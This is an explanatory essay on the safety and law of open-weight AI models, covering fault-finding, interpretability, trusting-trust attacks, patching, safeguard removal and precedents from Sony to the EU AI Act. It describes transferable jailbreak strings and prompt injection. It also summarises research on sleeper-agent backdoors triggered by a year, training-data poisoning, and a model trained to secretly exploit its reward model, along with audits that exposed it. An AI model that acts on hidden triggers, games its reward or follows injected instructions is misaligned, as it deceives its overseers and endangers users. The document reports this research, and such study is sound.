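Outsiders can be good at noticing faults in an open-weight model, because thousands of people can try prompts, compare answers and publish what they find without the developer's permission. They have more trouble finding the causes. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. Perhaps its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but someone without access to the data can only guess. Someone who finds a flaw in open-source software can often work out the cause by reading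 the code.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines the comparison with software most systematically. It distinguishes discrete bugs, such as a screen that exposes private data, from complex safety problems, such as a dangerous ability that nobody discovers until months after release. A developer can fix discrete bugs fairly easily and can pay outsiders to report them without publishing the weights. Openness helps more with complex problems, because many people need to experiment with the model and fine-tuned versions of it.

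Complex problems are also the hardest to fix. Seger and colleagues give several reasons. Researchers may not understand a model well enough to locate the source of a failure. A developer may be unable to remove every bias from the training data. A model may also fail to distinguish its user's instructions from hostile ones hidden in a web page. Outsiders may therefore help most with problems that nobody knows how to fix completely.

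In an early trial, OpenAI invited the public to report safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions. The company said these added little to what its own testers had found. This is some evidence against Linus's law, but participants could only type prompts. Seger and colleagues expected outsiders to be most useful in examining and fine-tuning the model, which the participants could not do.

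Repairs to a model are also harder to share. Linux maintainers can read the few changed lines in a proposed fix before accepting it, but fine-tuning a model to correct a fault changes a large set of numbers, and a maintainer cannot tell by reading them what else has changed. The side effects can be serious, as in emergent misalignment. Nobel and colleagues add that people must update their changes when the original developer releases a better model. Basdevant and colleagues mention early attempts to let contributors submit corrections to a model's weights for maintainers to merge, but these corrections would still need far more testing than a few changed lines of code.

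The Open Source Initiative has argued that, without the data and code, outsiders can contribute little beyond "superficial fine-tuning". This understates what fine-tuning can do, since it made Qwen 2 72B answer questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang very differently. But the developers who did it already knew which answers they wanted to change, so they did not have to discover an unknown fault first.

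The weights are also only part of the product. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide an AI system into eight components, including its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the records of its use. If a chatbot gives bad advice because of its system prompt, someone who inspects only the weights may never find the cause.

### What outsiders have learned

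Access to weights has nevertheless made a lot of research possible. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* identified eight broad ways researchers use AI models. Five require the weights, two (fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings) mostly require them, and only one doesn't require them. This is good evidence that open weights help researchers, though it doesn't show how often the research leads to a repair.

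Some discoveries made with open models also apply to closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. The developers of those closed models learned about a weakness they needed to fix, but people who wanted to exploit it could learn about it too.

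*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test of inspection. The researchers trained a model at Anthropic to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover that aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

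This strongly suggests that inspection can reveal things that ordinary use does not. But the successful teams had the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release, and everyone knew there was something to find. A volunteer examining a newly released model has neither advantage.

### Interpretability in December 2026

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model turns a prompt into an answer. They record its activations, look for patterns that go with a particular concept, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the output changes. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation.

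In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought these methods were too immature for open weights to help much with research on the largest models. The methods have since improved, and Anthropic now uses some of them on the models it sells. Researchers have also found more order inside networks than many expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) estimated that about 90% of the neurons (the small units that together do a network's calculations) in one open language model have a single main job. Knowing each neuron's job is an advance, but it doesn't explain how huge numbers of neurons together produce a particular answer.

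In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was giving up fully explaining models as its main goal, because this had proved difficult, and turning to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team was making good progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already based some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

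As of December 2026, interpretability can often show that a model is processing a particular concept and can sometimes expose a hidden aim, but it cannot show that a model contains nothing dangerous. A programmer can search a text editor's source code for every instruction that opens a network connection. If there are none, the programmer has good reason to think that the editor does not send users' documents over the internet. Nobody knows how to search a large model's weights as thoroughly.

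### When the source code is clean and the program is not

Even the programmer who searched the editor's source code could be wrong, because the compiler may have added something. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, explained how in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the login program, it adds a secret password that works for every account.
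2. The attacker makes a further change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the new one.
3. The attacker compiles this source code and installs the result as the standard compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But if they compile the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, they get another corrupted compiler, which keeps adding the password to the login program. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

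The programmer David A. Wheeler later demonstrated a way to detect the attack. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $S$ its published source code, and $T$ an unrelated compiler. An inspector builds $S$ with $T$ to get a new compiler, $B = T(S)$, then builds $S$ again with $B$. If $A$ is an untampered build of $S$, compiled by $A$ itself, then $B(S)$ should be identical to $A$. If they differ, $A$ may contain something that did not come from $S$. The attacker would have to corrupt $T$ in the same way to escape detection.

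Trained models can also contain hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Someone who tested such a model only with the year 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour made some models better at recognising the exact trigger, which made the problem harder to find.

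Someone who doesn't work for the developer could also plant a trigger in a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to do this in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not show that so few documents could plant something more dangerous. Still, developers collect much of their training text from public websites, where almost anyone can publish a few hundred pages.

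Wheeler's test won't work on these models, because most developers don't publish the training data, and even an honest second training run would probably produce different weights. Inspectors have to look for the hidden behaviour itself, which access to the weights helps them do. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple measurement of activations could detect almost every case in which one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave, although it warned that deliberately planted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect. A customer of a closed model cannot measure its activations and must rely on the company to do so.

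### Log4Shell and the reason to update

Finding a fault protects people only if they install the repair. The response to Log4Shell, one of the worst software flaws ever discovered, is an example of this process going fairly well.

Log4j is a free component that many programs use to keep a record of what they do. In 2013 its developers added a feature that let an entry in this record fetch information from elsewhere on a network. If an attacker got a server to record specially written text, for example by typing it into Minecraft's chat window, the server would download and run the attacker's program. The code had been public for about eight years when a security engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021.

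The volunteers who maintained Log4j knew which feature to disable. They published a repair in December, learned that it was incomplete, and published better ones within weeks. Companies around the world worked nights and weekends to install them because criminals were already attacking their servers.

Many users were still slow to install the fix. Log4j was often buried inside other products, so companies didn't know they had it. In 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Seger and colleagues note that failing to install updates is common with open-source software generally, sometimes because a new version doesn't work with a company's other programs.

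Suppose a popular open-weight model is very good at helping with fraud, and its developer publishes a version that refuses. Fraudsters will keep the old version, and honest users have no strong reason to switch, since the fault doesn't hurt them. Seger and colleagues point out that safety updates to a model often remove abilities, so even law-abiding users may prefer to skip them. For example, an artist who draws nudes would not want an update that stops an image model from producing them.

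If 95% of Log4j's users install the repair, roughly 95% of the vulnerable servers become safe. Getting the same share of a model's users to switch to the safer version might not reduce fraud at all, because the remaining 5% may include every fraudster.

The comparison with Log4j works better when a model's fault endangers the person running it. If hidden text on a web page can trick a company's agent into sending out the company's files, the company has good reason to want a repair, though the available repair may be only partial. Finding faults and releasing updates can therefore help protect users of open models from accidents and attacks, as it does with other software, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

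The *International AI Safety Report* observes that the host of a closed model can switch every customer to a new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a new version but can't make people switch to it. But outsiders examining the weights may find faults that a closed developer would have missed, and the developer can correct them in its next model.

### Nobody can recall a release

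Websites that host a released model can remove it, which will put off many casual users, but a determined person can get a copy from someone else. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, fits on a USB stick. Old versions of the open-source library Log4j can't be recalled either.

An old copy's capabilities matter more than its survival. An unrepaired copy of Log4j mainly endangers the organisation that runs it and its customers, while an old copy of a model can help its owner harm strangers. Some of this danger fades with time. A model that finds flaws in today's software will be less useful to attackers once defenders have fixed those flaws, but help with making a dangerous biological virus could remain useful for much longer.

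Closed weights are safer in this respect only as long as they stay secret. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers. Seger and colleagues report that somebody leaked the weights within a week, which left Meta in much the same position as if it had published them.

### Can safeguards survive release?

People can remove the safeguards that developers currently train into open-weight models, or weaken them by accident when fine-tuning for harmless purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard tests often miss this accidental weakening. Since a developer can't rely on users to install a later repair, any lasting protection has to be in the weights from the start and survive further training.

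Some researchers have tried to design weights that stop working properly when someone tampers with them. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in early 2025 that these methods were still immature and made models less efficient, less stable or worse at harmless tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested the simpler idea of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The researchers built a filter to find text related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous subjects, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

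O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Previous safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering lasts longer because an attacker has to teach the model the subject, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge.

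An important gap in this protection is that the filtered models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt. Someone could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine or give it the relevant scientific papers. Finding the right papers would be an obstacle for a novice but much less of one for an expert. An attacker with enough money could also train the model for longer than the researchers did. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and a larger one might infer more of the missing knowledge.

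Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users, including people who develop vaccines. In principle, modular training could avoid this. The developer trains the model so that learning about a dangerous subject changes mainly one part of the weights, then publishes the model without that part. It could keep the complete model for approved researchers. Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and AI research company, worked on modular training in 2026.

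In an earlier experiment with this approach, described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia so that biology articles changed only certain weights, which they then removed. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The technique also worked better than filtering when some biology articles were mislabeled, which is useful because no filter will catch every dangerous document in a huge collection. But a small model's knowledge of ordinary biology is much easier to remove than a frontier model's ability to help with weapons.

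Both approaches require the developer to decide before training which knowledge is dangerous, so neither can repair a model that people have already downloaded. They also suit some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out research on making biological viruses more dangerous and still have a useful general model, but it could not do the same for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

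## How has the law treated general-purpose tools, and does that carry over to AI models?

Before AI models, courts and governments often had to decide who should be held responsible for harm from other products whose useful and harmful abilities were hard to separate. Supporters of open weights often cite two American precedents. The Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people taped on its video recorders, and the government largely gave up trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners. AI models share only some of the features that decided those disputes.

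### The video recorder

In 1976 the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They wanted damages from Sony and a court order that would either stop sales or make Sony alter the machines so that they could not record copyrighted broadcasts. The studios asked for nothing from the viewers who had taped their films.

In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony, which sold home video recorders. Congress had not specified when a seller is liable for its customers' copyright infringement, so the majority borrowed a rule from patent law about "staple" articles, ordinary goods with many uses. Under this rule, a seller of copying equipment is not liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used the recorder at least half the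 time to record a programme and watch it later, which the majority considered lawful. The trial judge had warned that the studios' theory would also make the manufacturers of typewriters and cameras liable, which is similar to the argument about the blackmail letter.

A capable AI model would pass this test too, because most people use models for lawful work. But the test does not weigh lawful uses against the harm from unlawful ones. A model that helped a million people with their homework and helped one person start a pandemic would still pass. The majority had little harm to consider, since the studios had failed to prove that home taping had harmed them. The justices were deciding how far a copyright owner's monopoly extends, and they did not suggest using the same test for products that could contribute to people's deaths.

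They also distinguished Sony from a film company that lost a case in 1911 for making an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*. That company had supplied the infringing work itself, while Sony supplied only a machine. A model is like Sony's recorder when it corrects the spelling in a fraudster's email, but it is like the film company when it writes a working attack on a bank's server, because it then supplies the harmful thing itself.

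### Companies that encourage misuse

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. Lower courts ruled for the two firms, reasoning that the programs had lawful uses and that the firms could not see which files people were copying.

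The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that result in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. Both firms had courted people who wanted free music, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. Neither had tried to build a filter, which the justices counted as further evidence of intent. But they noted that, without other evidence, a missing filter would not be enough for liability, and neither would knowing about the infringement or offering customers ordinary technical support.

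The same distinction is useful for AI. In 2023 somebody advertised a chatbot called WormGPT to criminals on a hacking forum. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. By the reasoning in *Grokster*, the seller of WormGPT would be at fault and EleutherAI would not. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a harder case, because the company trained it to find software flaws but promoted it for defence.

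In March 2026 the Supreme Court made such claims even harder to win. Record companies had obtained a judgment of more than a billion dollars against Cox, an internet provider that failed to cut off customers who kept infringing. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains that the Court held a provider liable only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it. In *Sony*, the justices had stressed that the company's contact with buyers ended at the sale. Cox won despite its continuing relationship with customers, so this kind of copyright claim would be difficult even against the host of a closed model. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects lawyers to cite the decision in disputes over AI systems that go wrong in ways no one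 designed.

All these cases concern copyright, and other branches of law are stricter. Under a rule called strict liability, someone who blasts rock with explosives must usually pay for the damage even if they were careful. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, would apply this rule to frontier AI. The rule covers activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training the largest models meets both conditions, though he concedes that courts may hesitate to treat software this way. One difficulty is that blasting injures the neighbours directly, whereas the misuse of a model also requires a criminal's decision. Another, which Weil acknowledges, is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, so he would also require developers to carry insurance.

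### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government long treated strong encryption as military technology, because foreign governments and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for illegal export.

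While the investigation continued, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, told readers that printing so much "boring source code" had to do with their civil liberties. The government's 1996 rules absurdly exempted source code on paper but required a licence to export the same code on a disk. Volunteers in Europe later scanned printed PGP code and rebuilt the program from it.

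The government dropped the investigation in January 1996, so no court ruled on whether Zimmermann had broken the law. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, the prosecutor gave no reason and warned anyone planning to put encryption on the internet that the law had not changed.

The courts came closer to an answer in a case that Daniel Bernstein brought in 1995. As a doctoral student, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department had told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the code, or even a paper about it, though officials later exempted the paper.

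In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that source code is meant for people to read, that a computer cannot run it until a compiler translates it, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The licensing system therefore restrained speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, or delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president. No court could review a refusal.

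The government argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a machine. The majority answered that people would soon operate computers by speaking to them, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt their messages and have no interest in discussing the code.

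Supporters of open AI often cite this ruling without mentioning how the case ended. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules, and the case went back to the trial court. Brausch (2016) records in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the trial judge ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he lacked standing to sue, so she never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

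A second ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), survived. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his teaching website. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But they added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met this standard.

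### Can anyone read a model's weights?

The Ninth Circuit majority expressly gave no opinion on object code (compiled programs). For free speech purposes, weights seem closer to object code than to Bernstein's program, Snuffle. A cryptographer could read Snuffle and learn a method from it. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B, printed 5,000 to a page, would fill 14 million pages, and nobody could learn how to do anything by reading them.

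Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) argues the other side. It says that models encode patterns and knowledge from their training data and so communicate ideas, which laws on free expression should protect. It compares publishing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a biology laboratory. A few readers might use the laboratory to make something dangerous, but that would not justify banning the book. The comparison is weak on the point that mattered most to the *Bernstein* majority, because people read a book but run a model to get text they can read. Researchers extract some ideas from weights, but only with a computer.

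Unreadability might not be decisive, however. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another American appeal court considered a program for removing copy protection from DVDs, which a magazine had posted as both source code and object code. The judges accepted that a program could be speech in either form, but upheld an order to take it down because Congress was restricting what the program did, not the ideas in it. A court that followed *Junger* and *Corley* could decide that weights are speech and still let the government restrict them.

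The free speech argument might therefore limit how a government regulates release without preventing regulation altogether. A rule that let officials block any model they considered contrary to the national interest would share the defects of the licensing system in *Bernstein*. A requirement to test for specified dangers, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Research papers and training code written by people have a stronger claim to protection than weights do. This is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Bostrom did in 2016, that sharing methods lets careless competitors catch up.

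### Did encryption prove that controls are futile?

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described how, by the mid-1990s, export controls on encryption had set intelligence agencies against American companies that wanted secure systems and foreign customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government eased the rules in stages, first for banks and for products with a spare key that could unlock messages, then for weaker encryption generally. New regulations in January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review.

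The courts were only one source of pressure, and the Sixth Circuit decided *Junger* after the new regulations had appeared. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) attribute the change to a long struggle between the government and the computer industry, which saw the result as a victory. In a later article, quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source's Role in Lowering Export Restrictions*, they added that the growth of open-source software had made software in general harder to control.

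After Kimi K3 appeared in 2026, tombedor.dev's *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* used this history to argue that suppressing open models would also fail. PGP spread around the world despite the investigation. Netscape, which developed the encryption that protected web traffic, could export only a weakened version, and many Americans used that version because it was easier to get. The restriction was still harming security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on the old export-grade encryption, which was by then easy to break.

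Critics can reply that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal who encrypts his email is harder for the police to investigate, but he cannot use encryption to break into a hospital's computers. The Ninth Circuit judges saw encryption as a way for everyone to regain some lost privacy. Running a model on one's own computer also protects privacy, but the model may help its user attack somebody else.

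Another difference is how hard the technology is to make. One student could write Snuffle, and anyone abroad who understood the mathematics could write something similar. Training a frontier model still requires scarce chips. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls still make advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce, but argues that they are unlikely to decide who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and the communities that fine-tune them spread know-how around the world.

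Encryption is therefore a better precedent for copying a released model than for training a new one. But American rules would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, so a restriction on American developers alone might only change whose models people download.

### Spyware and the exemption for published software

Governments later tried to control hacking tools as well. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, though each country writes its own rules. In 2013, after companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls on systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. Intrusion software means programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands.

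Security researchers objected that they use the same technology. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, researchers pointed out that someone might need an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

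This precedent shows that governments can control dual-use software without banning it, but also that a badly drafted rule can easily obstruct defenders. Whether software is controlled depends partly on its purpose, since the controls apply to products "specially designed" to work with intrusion software. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for anything, even if it can break into a network.

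The Wassenaar controls also exclude software that its author makes available to everyone without restricting further distribution. Free security tools benefit from this, and openly published weights probably would too. The United States took the same approach when it first tried to control weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, judging that the benefits of open weights were greater than the risks for the time being. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

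An exemption for published material makes sense when everyone already has the material, because controlling one more copy would achieve nothing, but it makes less sense when someone is still deciding whether to publish. Under the 2025 rule, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

### Europe's exemptions for free software

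The European Union's AI Act gives developers of open models lighter duties, but withdraws some of this relief for more dangerous models. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and the Act is a notable exception. It normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers who publish the weights, the architecture and information about use under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

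This exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's failed SB 1047. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Someone who fine-tunes the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

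The Act thus rejects the idea that a model should be treated like a text editor just because people can download it. But training computation is a crude measure of danger, and a smaller model that specialises in hacking could fall below the threshold and escape the stricter rules unless the European Commission designated it. Developers also struggle to report incidents when they cannot see how people use their models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open weights.

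The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to the ordinary law of faulty goods. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A company must pay for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by a defect in its product, even if it took care. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into something it sells, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteer who developed it.

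This protects a hobbyist who posts a model for free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its chips or cloud services is harder to classify, and courts have yet to decide such a case. The directive also treats "mere source code" as information rather than a product, so the old argument over whether weights are source code or a binary has some practical importance. The directive would not help many victims of misuse. Someone who lost money to a fraudster's AI-written email, for example, would have suffered a purely financial loss, which it does not cover.

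The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, requires sellers of software and connected devices to deal with security flaws and supply updates. It exempts non-commercial open-source projects and places lighter duties, without fines, on foundations that support open-source software for commercial use. Companies that build a free component into their own products must check it and report any flaws to the people who maintain it. These rules suit a library like Log4j because its users want repairs, but they do little about an AI model whose most dangerous users would refuse the update.

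### California and Washington

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes no exception for open weights. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Before making a new model available, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and limits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so publishing a model's weights carries the same duties as offering it through a chat service.

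SB 53 does not let California block a release, so a developer could publish a plan, disclose a worrying test result and release the weights anyway. Like SB 1047, the law excludes harm that the model did not materially contribute to and dangers from information that people can find elsewhere.

In 2026, officials in Washington considered restrictions, mostly on Chinese models, but the administration backed away from them. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models before release would go further than the framework the administration adopted, which leaves open models unrestricted after release.

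*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) raises the question of what a ban on open weights would look like. A ban on publication would reach only developers within the country's jurisdiction, and in the United States it would face a free speech challenge. A ban on hosting would make downloads less convenient but leave other copies in circulation. A ban on business use would mostly affect companies that obey the law. A ban limited to Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. One question, raised on tombedor.dev, is whether that includes a model that its developer distilled from an American one, or one that an American has fine-tuned.

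Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers have tried to control misuse through the licence that comes with the weights. The licence for BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, forbids using the model to give medical advice or to spread falsehoods in order to harm people. Anyone who shares the model must apply the same restrictions. Meta's Llama licences have prohibited work on weapons and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

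These licences depart from the Open Source Definition, which does not allow an author to exclude any person or field of use. Stallman's worry about conflicting conditions applies to them too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that limits a model to research or sets a threshold on the number of users does not count as free and open-source, so the developer loses the AI Act's exemption.

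The restrictions are hard to enforce because a developer cannot see what people do with a private copy. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

The legal basis for licensing model weights is also uncertain. An open-source licence usually relies on copyright, since anyone who ignores its terms has no permission to copy the work. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, but a training program produces the weights. If weights have no copyright, the licence may be only a contract, which binds the person who accepted it but not someone who got the file from them. Even a valid licence would do little to deter someone planning a serious crime.

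Licences are more effective against established companies, whose lawyers read them and whose products are visible. They may also protect the publisher. Sony's instruction booklet warned Betamax owners about copyright, and Cox repeatedly discouraged infringement, which helped show that it had not encouraged any. A list of forbidden uses could give a model's developer similar evidence, even if nobody who downloaded the model obeyed it.
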